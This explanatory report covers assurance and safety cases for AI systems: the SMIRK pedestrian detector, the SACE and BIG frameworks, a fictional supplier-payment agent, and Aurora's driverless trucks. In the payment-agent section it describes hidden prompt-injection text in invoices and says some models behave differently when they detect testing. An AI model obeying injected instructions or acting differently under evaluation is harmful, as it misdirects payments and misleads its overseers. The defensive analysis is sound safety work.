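The breakdown by type of pedestrian is more worrying. Of the 2,762 lost detections, 13 were of the businesswoman, 203 of the child and 2,546 of the construction worker. All three pedestrians followed the same scripts, so each should appear in about a third of the close-range images. If so, the component missed the construction worker in about 8% of the worker's images, which is over the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues examined children in detail as the most troublesome group and found a miss rate of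 0.81% at the same range, about a tenth of the construction worker's. Clothing is a plausible explanation, because nobody in the training data was dressed as a construction worker.

The problem began with the wording of a requirement meant to prevent ghost braking, which is braking for something that is not a pedestrian. The developers required the component to reject anything that does not resemble the training data, and that may include a pedestrian such as a construction worker. SMIRK also follows a policy of "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so one wrong rejection can stop it braking for the same person in later images. This policy looks like a single point of failure, and *The Safety of Autonomy* names the search for such points as an old safety principle that still applies to autonomous systems.

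When the system is in doubt, not braking is tolerable only because a driver can take over. Hawkins and colleagues advise accounting for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, whenever a human is the fallback. A driver who has come to trust the system may react late.

### Simulated drives

For the deployment stage, the developers tested the whole system in 25 drives towards a pedestrian and 13 towards a simple shape, then repeated all 38 with small random changes. They chose the 25 from 2,430 possible combinations of distance, speed, angle and appearance, aiming to include every pair of values at least once. This method finds faults that depend on two factors efficiently, but it can miss those that depend on three.

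SMIRK began braking at the first possible moment in all 25 pedestrian drives and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which had barely slowed by the time of the collision. In the other, braking cut the car's speed from 11 to about 3 metres per second before the collision. The learned component met its requirements in both drives, which shows that a vehicle can still hit someone when the component works as specified.

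SMIRK never braked for a shape in 26 runs, including the repeats. Even if those runs had been independent and representative, a ghost-braking rate of about 11% would still be plausible under the 3/n bound. The construction worker appeared in only four of the 25 pedestrian drives, so these tests were unlikely to expose the detector's problem with him.

### What remains unproven

In simulation, SMIRK's network learned what to ignore from only scenery and a cylinder. A real country road also has dogs, signposts and bin bags, so the low false-detection rate is little evidence of how often ghost braking would occur there. The radar model was also crude, with one signature for all pedestrians and another for all shapes. Even switching to a different simulator could change the results considerably, as some of the same researchers had found in earlier work.

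The size of the test set can also mislead, because the 208,884 verification images are far from independent trials. They came from 1,888 scripted scenarios, and neighbouring frames of the same scene are nearly identical.

Requirements on average performance leave rare inputs largely unprotected. If wheelchair users made up 5% of the close-range images, a network could miss every one of them and still meet the 7% limit. In a milder example from SMIRK's results, the complete component missed 22% of pedestrians touching the edge of the picture, who appeared in only 0.5% of the verification images. The developers recorded this weakness in their log of known errors. Applying the limits separately to each important group would have made this problem and the construction worker's harder to overlook, but developers can only set limits for groups they have thought of.

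The case also leaves out deliberate attacks because SMIRK's developers followed the scope of ISO 21448, which excludes them. That standard covers hazards that arise when a vehicle function works as designed but is not good enough.

Nobody put their name to accepting SMIRK's residual risk. Borg and colleagues report that their industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names on anything that might suggest liability, and that legal discussions can stall such projects completely. The researchers removed most of the record of which partner had contributed what, and added disclaimers that leave all risk with the user. This is understandable for a research demonstration, but it means people can learn very little about sign-off from SMIRK, even though it shows how to build an argument.

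### From the component to the whole system

AMLAS covers the learned component, and York has since published methods for the rest of the case, including SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments, 2022). *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how SACE works. The top claim in a SACE argument is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The argument then divides into safety inside the intended operating conditions and safety outside them. For SMIRK, the second part would have to cover what the car does when dusk falls or a second pedestrian appears.

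Within the operating conditions, SACE starts from hazardous scenarios and derives safety requirements and limits on how people may use the system. It repeats this at each level of the design until some requirements reach the learned component, where AMLAS takes over. AMLAS assumes that the component's requirements are right, whereas SACE requires an argument that they are. SACE also marks claims that need a separate argument to justify confidence in them, such as the claim that the developers have found all the hazardous scenarios. Whole-vehicle safety cases, such as the one for Aurora's driverless trucks, have to work at this level.

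The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) Argument adds an ethical layer above SACE. "Balanced" means weighing safety against other values such as privacy and fairness. "Integrated" means connecting the ethical, system and technical arguments so that a reader can trace a risk from one to another. "Grounded" means keeping established safety practice, including paying attention to context and matching effort to risk. The ethical argument has to show that benefits, remaining risks and restrictions on people's autonomy are distributed fairly among everyone affected. A detector that fails mostly on construction workers would be a problem for this argument even if its average miss rate were acceptable.

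Habli and colleagues illustrate the tracing with a learning system that recommends treatment for sepsis. A sudden change in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can seriously harm a patient. The original system recommended large changes in 35% of cases, while clinicians had made them in 3% of the same cases. To reduce this hazard, researchers added a penalty for such changes to the training formula and altered one of the inputs, and the rate fell to 8%. That was still more than twice the clinicians' rate, so the example is better evidence for the method than for the system's safety.

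The BIG Argument has a separate module for general-purpose models, such as the language models inside most AI agents. The developer must show either that each dangerous capability cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk. Someone who adapts the model for a particular task can link this module to a task-specific one. Habli and colleagues say that such arguments are at an early stage and have not had independent scrutiny, and they call for case studies of actual AI systems. The BIG Argument is a template with short examples. SMIRK is much narrower, but it includes the complete evidence that the template lacks.

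A broader framework still leaves doubt about completeness. Burton and colleagues expect that together their proposed additions "may go some way" towards closing the gap with conventional safety-critical systems. They want developers to keep revising the argument and to be open about the strength of each claim. For SMIRK, that might mean publishing the miss rate for the construction worker beside the average, and saying that nobody knows how either would change on a real road.

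Car makers also now have more formal guidance than SMIRK's developers had. ISO 21448, still a draft when they did the work, became a full international standard in June 2022. In December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and AI in road vehicles, which Borg and colleagues had mentioned as a future standard. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a document that ISO issues before it has the agreement needed for a full standard and must replace or withdraw within six years.

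## A payment agent: building the argument for software that acts through tools

SMIRK's only action is to brake. An AI agent that works through tools can take many actions, and the company using it often rents the underlying model from another firm. An assurance case for an agent therefore has to cover the actions its tools permit and account for the fact that the other firm can change the model.

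The example in this section is a wholesaler that uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The company, the agent and the test results are fictional, but the arithmetic would work the same way for a real company. When an invoice arrives by email, the agent reads it, looks up the purchase order and sends a request to the company's payment service, which is ordinary software. An AI developer hosts the language model and charges the wholesaler for using it. The agent makes 100,000 payments a year, or about 400 each working day. Its mistakes lose money but don't endanger lives, so the argument for using it is an assurance case but not a safety case.

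### The claims and their types

- Top claim: the agent pays invoices without unacceptable loss from wrong payments.
- Acceptance criterion: at most 5 wrong payments a year leave the company's account. A payment is wrong if it has the wrong recipient or amount, repeats an earlier payment, or covers a bill that the company does not owe.
- Operating conditions: invoices of up to £1,000, in English and in pounds, from suppliers that staff have already approved; one named version of the model, with one prompt and one set of tools. Staff pay all other invoices themselves.
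- Sub-claim A: permissions limit the damage that the agent can do.
- Sub-claim B: the agent rarely tries to pay wrongly.
- Sub-claim C: a separate check stops most wrong payments before the money leaves.
- Sub-claim D: staff notice changes in time to stop the agent before it exceeds the criterion.

Sub-claim A limits the size of the losses, and B and C limit their number. The argument includes sub-claim D because the other three can stop being true.

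The evidence each sub-claim needs depends on the type of claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and develops reusable templates from them. The templates sort claims into three types. An assertion-based claim is that a system is safe, either outright or compared with another system. A constraint-based claim holds only within stated limits, and a capability-based claim is that the system cannot do the harmful thing. The templates also sort arguments and evidence, and the payment case fits these categories roughly as follows.

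| Sub-claim | Type of claim | Type of argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Permissions | Capability-based | Control: limits outside the model hold | Settings, and attempts to break the limits |
| B. Few errors | Constraint-based: true within the operating conditions | Threshold: the error rate is below a stated figure | Empirical: 3,000 test tasks |
| C. Separate check | Constraint-based: true for the kinds of error tested | Barrier: a second safeguard works when the first fails | Empirical: planted errors |
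| D. Changes noticed | Constraint-based: true while monitoring works | Change control, and comparison of new versions with old | Operational: logs, alarms and approval records |

The types overlap, as Lee and colleagues intend, but sorting the claims is still useful because it shows when the evidence is of the wrong kind. For example, supporting a claim about what a system cannot do requires inspecting the mechanism or attacking it, and a good average score on ordinary tasks does not help.

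### Limits outside the model

The payment service refuses any request above £1,000. If the company had only written "never pay more than £1,000" in the agent's prompt, the limit would depend on the model following that instruction. Lee and colleagues call a claim "control-based" if it rests on something outside the model and "intrinsic" if it rests on the model's own behaviour. An assessor can test the payment service's limit in an afternoon, but showing that the model follows the instruction would take the same kind of statistical evidence as sub-claim B.

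The company needs a daily limit as well as a cap on each payment, because 100,000 payments of up to £1,000 each give the agent authority over as much as £100 million a year. Suppose the average invoice is £200, so that a normal day's payments come to £80,000. A daily limit of £120,000 would leave room for busy days and restrict what an attacker who controlled the agent could take in a day. The company also needs a limit for each supplier, since a supplier could split a £5,000 bill into five smaller ones to stay within the £1,000 cap.

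The most useful restriction is probably on who can receive money. The agent can pay only into bank accounts on a list that it has no permission to edit, and staff add an account only after phoning the supplier. *Accountable partial understanding* recommends that people set such limits in advance and that the agent have no part in writing them.

The evidence for sub-claim A is a record showing that someone using the agent's live credentials tried to pay £1,001, exceed the daily total and add a bank account, and that each attempt failed. These limits don't prevent a small overpayment to a genuine supplier, so the case also needs evidence of how often the agent makes errors.

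### How far testing gets

The agent completes 3,000 representative test tasks without a wrong payment. An error rate of up to about 0.1% remains plausible under the 3/n bound. At 100,000 payments a year, that would mean up to 100 wrong payments, which could cost up to £100,000 under the £1,000 cap. The true figure may be much lower, but these tests cannot establish that.

The criterion of 5 errors a year is an error rate of 0.005%, and showing by testing alone that the agent meets it would take about 60,000 tests without an error. Marking them at two minutes each would take a person 2,000 hours. A single error would raise the number of tests needed to about 95,000. The agent would also have to be much better than the criterion to have a good chance of passing. An agent that would make exactly 5 errors a year has only a 5% chance of getting through 60,000 tests without an error, while one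 that would make a single error every three years has a chance of about 80%.

The wholesaler could instead claim that the agent is no worse than its clerks. Lee and colleagues recommend comparative claims where nobody knows the right answer. Their example is a government pilot in which OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who score each supplier's bid for a contract. In 200 synthetic cases, inconsistency averaged 2.8% between the AI and the human reviewer and 3.0% between two humans, and they conclude that the system can be safely adopted. The gap is less than half of one case, so at most the result shows that the two arrangements are similarly consistent. It doesn't show that the scores are accurate, since two reviewers can agree on a bad bid. Invoices usually do have a right answer, so the wholesaler can count errors directly.

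### A separate check, and why it may fail with the agent

A check before payment can close the gap with fewer tests. If it stops 95% of the agent's wrong payments, 100 errors become 5, and the case meets its criterion with the original 3,000 tests. The company can easily test the check by planting wrong payments among correct ones and counting how many the check misses. If the check misses none of 60 planted payments, the 3/n bound puts its miss rate at no more than 5%.

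Together, the two results give less than 95% confidence. Each bound comes from a method that can be wrong 5% of the time, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be up to 10%. To keep that chance to 5%, the company could require 97.5% confidence from each test, which takes about 3,700 clean tasks and 72 planted errors.

The bigger problem is that the planted errors may not resemble the agent's own. The agent made no mistakes in testing, so the company has no examples to copy. If the check catches 95% of the planted errors but only half of the agent's own, 50 wrong payments a year will get through, costing up to £50,000.

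This can happen when the same cause makes both the agent and the check fail. Suppose that 47 of the 100 errors come from invoices that the agent and the check both misread, such as a poor scan in which a 1 looks like a 7. The check misses all 47 and about 3 of the other 53. Even 5 shared errors would leave about 10 wrong payments, twice what the criterion allows.

A second language model that checks the same document is likely to share the first model's errors. *Accountable partial understanding* argues that two models with the same prompts, tools, data sources and organisational incentives are not genuinely independent. A better check would use ordinary code to compare the payment request with the purchase order and the warehouse's record of what arrived. The agent cannot edit either record, and a poor scan does not affect them. The check would still fail if the purchase order was wrong,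 and a cleaning or repair bill may have no delivery record.

Having an employee approve every payment is not necessarily better. Checking 400 payments a day at one minute each takes nearly seven hours, and an employee who sees only the agent's summary will probably accept any misreading in it. *Accountable partial understanding* calls a person in this position a "liability sink", because they take on the organisation's responsibility without being able to understand or challenge what the system does.

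The best evidence about the check comes from errors the agent makes in use. The wholesaler can find some of these by comparing its payments with suppliers' monthly statements. The wholesaler would be sensible to run the agent on only a small share of invoices until it has several months of these comparisons.

### Defeaters particular to agents

The payment case has at least four defeaters that a case for ordinary accounting software would mostly avoid.

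Invoices can contain hostile instructions. An attacker might write, in white text on a white background, that a supplier's bank details have changed, or that a bill is urgent and needs no purchase order. Clean results on ordinary invoices provide almost no evidence about this risk, because an attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it many times. The company can hire people to attack the agent, but its main defense is the list of bank accounts, which no text in an invoice can alter, so an outsider can't redirect the money. A dishonest supplier already on the list could still use hidden text to get paid for goods it never sent, up to the supplier limit, unless the check catches it.

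Real invoices may also differ from those in the tests. Tests drawn from last year's invoices leave out a supplier's new layout or a new type of credit note. The company can send unfamiliar documents to staff, but it has to identify them first, and a learned filter can do this badly, as SMIRK's detector shows. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so the results can mislead even when the tests closely match the real work.

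Errors can build up when the agent handles many invoices in one session. Suppose it wrongly notes that a supplier's prices exclude tax, and then adds 20% to the next forty bills. Tests that start each task with an empty memory would never reveal this. The company could test whole sessions of 50 invoices, but 3,000 invoices make only 60 sessions. Even if all 60 passed, the failure rate could plausibly be 5%, or 100 bad sessions a year, each with perhaps dozens of wrong payments. Clearing the agent's memory after every invoice is simpler, but the agent then cannot remember which bills it has paid, so the payment service has to check for duplicates.

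The developer may update the model without telling anyone. Lee and colleagues point out that the owner of such a system cannot count on keeping the version it tested. The wholesaler can pay for a fixed version, record the version number with each payment, and repeat 300 of its test tasks every night. If an update raised the error rate to 1%, a night's tests would have a 95% chance of producing at least one error. At an error rate of 0.1%, the chance would be about 26%. A fixed version also only delays the problem, because the developer will eventually withdraw that version.

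### Noticing changes in time

The fewer wrong payments the check stops, the faster the company has to react. Suppose an update raises the error rate to 1%, or 4 wrong payments a day. If the check still stops 95% of them, one gets through every five working days and the year's allowance of 5 lasts 25 working days. If the check stops only half, the allowance lasts two and a half days.

The errors that the check stops can give early warning that the error rate has risen. At the highest error rate that is plausible given the original tests, the check should stop about two wrong payments a week. The company could set an alarm to go off when the check stops four in one day, and false alarms would then occur about once in six years. If the error rate jumped to 1%, the alarm would have roughly an even chance of going off each day. The alarm would not detect errors that the check misses, so the company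 would depend on complaints to find them, and a supplier that is paid twice may not complain.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) shows why the assumptions behind such a timetable belong in the case. Its hypothetical argument about cyberattacks includes the claim that a developer can detect a new type of attack and take its model offline within seven days. The paper supports this claim by adding up the times for three steps, but the total is right only if nobody delays between steps. The wholesaler's total would be wrong if an alarm went off on a Friday evening and nobody read it until Monday while the agent kept paying.

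A living or dynamic assurance case is one that its owners keep revising as the system changes. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports that 6 of the 19 practitioners interviewed gave this kind of "live" model as a reason for preparing a case. But Lee and colleagues found that at most about 10% of the studies they reviewed linked claims to monitoring and management decisions after deployment.

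Lee and colleagues offer a template for updates. The owner shows that the update followed a change procedure, that the new version is no worse than the old one, that live measurements are within limits set beforehand, and that someone approved the revised case. The comparison with the old version is too weak, because it requires only "no statistically significant degradation". Suppose the old version made no errors in 3,000 tests and the new one makes four. If the two were equally good, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that all four errors came from the new version, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. But with four errors in 3,000 tests, the new version could plausibly have an error rate of 0.3%, or about 300 attempted wrong payments a year. A new version should therefore have to meet the original limit again.

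*Accountable partial understanding* also suggests testing whether the case is kept up to date. An auditor could deliberately change one of the agent's permissions and time how long it takes someone to mark the affected claim as invalid. The paper recommends reducing an agent's authority when the evidence gets weaker. After a model update, for example, the wholesaler could cut the cap from £1,000 to £100 until the new version passes its tests, so that 100 errors would cost at most £10,000. The paper reports no measurements of how well these proposals work.

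Software could do some of the updating. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes revising confidence in claims using safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken while the system is in use. Lee and colleagues expect practical difficulties with living cases, including more live data than anyone can process and a lack of common standards for revising arguments automatically.

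### Putting a number on confidence

Some researchers want to express confidence in the whole case as a number. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident in sub-claim A, 95% in B, 80% in C and 90% in D. These figures are degrees of belief in the claims, not success rates for payments. If the doubts are independent, confidence that all four claims hold is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90, or about 68%. If no two of the claims could be false together, the doubts add up to 36%, leaving 64% confidence. If the doubts overlap completely, confidence is 80%, the same as for the weakest claim.

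More elaborate methods also assign a figure to each reasoning step. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, use Subjective Logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. If r counts the evidence for a claim and s the evidence against it, the usual formulas are:

- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
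- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

A check that catches all 60 planted errors gets a belief of 60/62, or 0.97, and an uncertainty of 0.03, while an untested check gets an uncertainty of 1. The separate uncertainty figure distinguishes missing evidence from bad results, which a single percentage cannot do. Herd and colleagues then combine the opinions from the bottom of the argument to the top. In their small example, belief in the top claim was only 0.86 even with full belief in every piece of evidence, because each reasoning step added some uncertainty.

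Many practitioners distrust such figures. Of the 19 interviewed, 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. The interviewers recruited from their own professional networks, so the proportions are a rough guide. Some respondents doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative evidence to a single number.

Pieces of evidence may also depend on each other. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that some of their main operations assume independent evidence and that this assumption often fails in practice, for example when several measurements use the same data. If the wholesaler had only 30 different planted errors and used each one twice, the calculated uncertainty would fall from 6% to 3%, even though the repeats added no new information.

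Small doubts about individual pieces of evidence can also greatly reduce confidence in the whole case. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) collected six published cases with an average of 110 pieces of evidence. If a case needed all 110 to be sound, and an assessor was 99% sure of each independently, overall confidence would be only 33%. Assessors might then be tempted to raise their estimates until the result looked acceptable.

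Diemert and Weber also estimate the work involved, though they did not time anyone. For a case with about 350 elements, their figures are 13 hours for their own method, Certus, 14 for one based on Bayesian networks, and 26 for one based on Dempster-Shafer theory, a generalisation of probability. Eleven of the 13 hours for Certus come from assuming that judging a piece of evidence takes five minutes, which seems short for a test report.

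A more basic objection is that nobody has shown the figures are right. Barrett and colleagues cite a review by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, which found that proponents usually illustrated their methods with examples rather than testing them in controlled experiments. The review also found that some methods could give implausible results. Rushby and Bloomfield, whose Assurance 2.0 includes a way of calculating confidence, say the absolute values mean little and recommend using them only for comparisons.

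Comparisons can still be useful. In the payment case, raising confidence in the check from 80% to 95% would lift the overall figure from 68% to 80%, while raising confidence in sub-claim D from 90% to 95% would lift it only to 71%. The company should therefore work on the check first. Barrett and colleagues also give a formula for what a second piece of evidence adds. With C for the claim and E₁ and E₂ for the two pieces of evidence, it is:

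P(C | E₁ and E₂) = P(C | E₁) × P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

Suppose the assessor is 95% confident in the claim after the first test, and that a second test would certainly succeed if the claim is true. If the second test would also succeed 90% of the time when the claim is false, a success raises confidence only to 95.5%. If it would succeed 20% of the time when the claim is false, a success raises confidence to 99%. Another batch of similar invoices is likely to be the weaker kind of test, while a comparison with suppliers' statements is likely to be the stronger kind.

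The alternative is to judge confidence by the doubts. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) bases it on the number and severity of the defeaters that the case's authors have considered and dealt with. Some methods report just a count, such as "two out of four resolved", but an author can improve the count by adding easy defeaters. A list of the open doubts, with the likely consequences of each, would probably be more useful to the person signing than a count or a percentage.

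### Signing for a model that someone else trained

Neither company can support the whole argument alone, because the developer has never seen the wholesaler's invoices and the wholesaler cannot inspect the model's training. A modular case lets each company argue the claims for which it has evidence. The developer addresses how it trained the model and when it plans to change it, and the wholesaler addresses its own invoices and permissions. The wholesaler's case then cites the developer's claims together with their conditions.

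The developer would have to warrant at least the following:

- which version it is supplying, and that it will give notice, say 90 days, before changing or withdrawing it
- how the model performed in stated tests, including tests with hostile instructions, and how the developer set those tests up
- which weaknesses it knows about, and that it will report new ones promptly

The wholesaler must show that its use meets the developer's conditions, and then argue sub-claims A to D with its own evidence. The developer's module can easily fail to support the wholesaler's. Suppose the developer warrants that its model obeyed fewer than 1 in 200 hidden instructions when the customer's software marked documents as untrusted. If the wholesaler's software passes invoices to the model without marking them, the warranty is accurate but does not apply. Even if it does apply, an attacker who sends several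 hundred invoices containing hidden instructions might get the model to obey one or two.

Herd and colleagues suggest that a module supplied across a company boundary should come with two judgements: how far to believe the conclusion if the supplied claim is true, and how far if it is false. They do not work through an example with two organisations. For the wholesaler, the second judgement is more revealing because it shows how much protection remains if the developer is wrong.

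If the developer will not warrant anything, the wholesaler can still build a case that assumes the model may do whatever its permissions allow. The argument then rests mainly on sub-claim A, and the worst loss is £120,000 for each day the agent runs before someone stops it. A company that could not survive that loss should lower the limit or leave the agent switched off.

The developer signs only for its own claims. Someone at the wholesaler with authority over the money, such as the finance director, has to accept the residual risk. *Accountable partial understanding* points out that an agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the organisation has assigned that responsibility to someone. It recommends a register of what remains unknown, in which each entry has an owner and may have an expiry date. The wholesaler's register would record that nobody knows how well the check catches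 the agent's real errors. The finance director might accept that for three months with a £100 cap, but not for a year with a £1,000 cap.

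## Aurora's driverless trucks: a company's own safety case and its outside review

Aurora Innovation, based in Pittsburgh, runs heavy trucks on public highways in the southern United States with nobody driving them. It used a safety case to decide when the trucks were ready. Aurora has published an outline of that case, and an outside firm has reviewed it. Most of the evidence is private, so outsiders have to judge the case by its structure and by how better-informed people reacted to it.

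### The published framework

Aurora uses a Safety Case Framework, a master list of claims for both trucks and cars. The top claim is that its self-driving vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Five branches support this claim, with 460 claims beneath them, according to slides from Aurora (2024).

| Branch | What it claims | Number of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Proficient | The vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation | 239 |
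| Fail-Safe | It is acceptably safe when something breaks | 45 |
| Continuously Improving | Aurora evaluates and fixes every safety issue it finds that poses an unreasonable risk | 57 |
| Resilient | The vehicle is acceptably safe under foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events | 79 |
| Trustworthy | The company itself is trustworthy | 40 |

The last branch is about the company, not the vehicle. The organisations behind the Nimrod safety case would have found it hard to support.

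Staff select the claims that apply to each vehicle and use, which Aurora (2022) calls tailoring. A truck with an operator behind the wheel needed about 200 claims, and a truck without one needed almost 500, presumably because nobody is there to take over when the system fails. Aurora then assigns each claim to a team, which has to produce the evidence for it.

The "Continuously Improving" branch, for example, includes claim G3.1: "Safety performance indicators are measured, analyzed, and used to monitor safety." According to Aurora, the evidence for a claim may be test results, peer reviews, audits or assessments. Once a team is confident in its evidence, the company assesses whether that evidence is sufficient. The public can see little of the detail beneath G3.1 because Aurora publishes only the top four levels of the framework.

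Neither the top claim nor the five branches gives an acceptance criterion. When Aurora announced the framework in 2021, its safety chief, Nat Beuse, asked what "acceptably safe" means and began his answer by breaking the claim into parts. Breaking it up makes the claim easier to examine, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### UL 4600 and indicators that can prove a claim wrong

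The main American standard for such cases is UL 4600, which the standards body UL first published in 2020. It lists what a safety case for an autonomous product has to address, including hazards, machine learning, maintenance and the behaviour of people nearby. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a minimum number of test miles. Two companies could follow it and accept very different levels of risk, so conforming to it is evidence that a case is thorough but not that the vehicle is safe enough.

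UL 4600 also asks for safety performance indicators. Each is a measurement tied to a particular claim, with a threshold beyond which the company has to treat the claim as doubtful. A bad value therefore counts against the safety case even if there has been no crash.

Suppose a company claims that its truck detects slower traffic early enough to brake gently. It could use the number of hard-braking events per 10,000 miles as an indicator. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the state defines such an event as one in which the vehicle loses at least 3 metres per second of speed while decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. A loaded truck cannot brake as hard as a car, so the company would probably need a lower threshold.

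If the safety case predicts one event per 10,000 miles, the company might set the threshold at two. A month with a rate of five would mean that the claim is wrong for that month's roads or weather, and the company would have to restrict the trucks until it found the cause. The wholesaler's alarm for stopped payments works the same way. The braking indicator misses obstacles that the truck never detects, because the truck doesn't brake for them. The company would need a second indicator, such as how far away the truck first detects each obstacle.

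### Closing the case, and the return of the observer

Aurora calls a safety case "closed" when it is complete and the trucks may operate under it. Its Safety Review Board, a group of senior leaders and executives, makes that decision and can approve the planned operation, attach conditions or postpone it. In a 2024 audit reported by Business Wire, the testing company TÜV SÜD praised Aurora for making its safety organisation independent and for seeking outside advice.

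The board's members still work for a company that needs to launch its product. Jacobs reports in *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route* that Aurora lost $816 million in 2025 on revenue of $3 million. This arrangement makes it more important that someone outside the company can challenge the safety case, although a duty holder nearly always has a commercial interest, and executives at least have the authority to stop a launch.

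Transport Topics' *Aurora Debuts First Driverless Trucking Service in US* reports that Aurora closed its safety case before it removed the human operators, and shared the case with two federal agencies and several Texas agencies. Regular deliveries between Dallas and Houston began around 1 May 2025. The Trucker reported that the system had by then driven just over 1,200 miles without a driver.

Less than three weeks later, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat. PACCAR, which built the trucks, had asked for this "because of certain prototype parts in their base vehicle platform". An observer who had been riding in the back on some trips moved to the front. In Aurora's *Updating our driverless operations*, chief executive Chris Urmson wrote that the company was confident it did not need anyone in the driver's seat, citing the nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests behind the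 safety case.

Aurora said the observer would not operate the vehicle, but Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat* (2025) reported that the observer could intervene if needed. If the observer could brake or steer, miles without a crash would be weaker evidence that the truck is safe with nobody in the cab.

Transport Topics' *Aurora Reverses Course, Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat* interpreted Urmson's post as a sign that the two companies disagreed. PACCAR did not respond to the publication's questions. PACCAR may have known something about its parts that the safety case had missed, which would be a gap in the "Fail-Safe" branch. Or it may have accepted Aurora's argument but wanted to take less risk with a truck that carried its name. Either way, the case satisfied Aurora's board but not the vehicle's supplier. The payment agent's owner has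 a similar problem, because part of its argument depends on a component that another company understands better.

In July 2026 Aurora launched a second generation of trucks, made by International, with nobody in the front seats. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that Aurora closed its safety case again before the launch, and that a roadside-assistance worker may ride in the back on some trips. PACCAR and Volvo had still not fully approved running trucks without an observer, according to a Morgan Stanley note quoted in FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware*.

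### What Edge Case reviewed

Aurora hired Edge Case, an American safety engineering firm, to review the safety case in early 2026. The review took three months. Edge Case examined the structure of the whole case and a sample of claims that it chose itself. It compared them with safety elements published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety agency, and with industry standards, including UL 4600 and ISO 26262, which covers faults in vehicle electronics.

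Edge Case found the safety case "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained". These findings are useful. Many of the military safety cases that British auditors read after the Nimrod review, for example, were not actively maintained. But none of these three findings is a judgment that the trucks are acceptably safe. The press release goes further, saying that the audit emphasises the system's "readiness for America's highways", but it does not give the sample size or list any faults.

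How much a sample can establish depends on how many claims are bad. Suppose the case has 460 claims and the reviewers pick 60 at random. If 23 of the claims have poor evidence, the reviewers have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one claim has poor evidence, their chance of finding it is 60 in 460, or 13%, and they would have to check 437 claims to raise that to 95%. A single wrong claim can be enough to cause a disaster, and a false claim about fire suppression might have been enough on the Nimrod.

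Reviewers can improve on a random sample by starting with the claims that would cause the most harm if false. Reading the whole structure also helps because it can expose missing claims, which no sample of existing claims will contain. But a sampled review still gives stronger evidence about how carefully the company generally works than about every hazard.

According to the press release, Urmson sits on Edge Case's board of directors but is not involved in selecting projects or in "reviewing or influencing report content". That addresses direct interference, but it is still awkward for Edge Case to judge the work of a company whose chief executive helps oversee Edge Case. Readers can give the review some weight, especially on structure, but it would deserve more if Edge Case had no such tie or if the full report were public.

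The timing also limits what the review could do, because the trucks had already been running for months. Torc, a rival, makes a third party's endorsement of its safety case a condition of driverless deployment, so its assessor can delay a launch. Torc also uses Edge Case as its assessor, which suggests that few firms do this work. Waymo (2025), which runs driverless taxis, announced that TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme.

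Methods for reviewing vehicle safety cases are less developed than methods for writing them. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Wagner, 2026), a paper for the engineering society SAE, proposes a three-stage method that treats argument and evidence separately. Reviewers trace the developer's argument to cases that others have already reviewed, such as the Open Autonomy Safety Case, then use a structured process to judge the quality of the evidence. Wagner applied the method to several developers' work while it was under way, so that the developers could fix gaps early.

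For Aurora's claim G3.1, a reviewer might first check that the reference case has a matching claim and that Aurora's argument addresses the same points. The reviewer would then ask for the indicators, their thresholds and a record of what staff did when a value crossed one. A company with only a dashboard would pass the first check but fail the second. Comparing the two cases finds omissions quickly, but it is less likely to reveal a hazard that both leave out. It may also encourage companies to copy the reference case.

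### Why road miles cannot carry the argument

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far a company would have to drive its autonomous vehicles to show that they were safe. Human drivers in the United States were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n bound, a fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years. Showing that they were modestly better than people would take billions of miles.

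Aurora had driven nearly 440,000 miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, about one six-hundredth of RAND's figure of 275 million. It expects to have more than 200 trucks by the end of the year. If 200 trucks each drove 200,000 miles a year, they would reach RAND's figure in about seven years. That timescale is no longer unrealistic, but the evidence would still come long after the decision it was supposed to inform.

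The miles also don't all come from the same system. Jacobs reports four major software releases between April 2025 and early 2026. The first handled only daytime driving between Dallas and Houston, and later ones added night driving and new routes. The new hardware followed in July. Each change makes the miles already driven weaker evidence about the truck now on the road.

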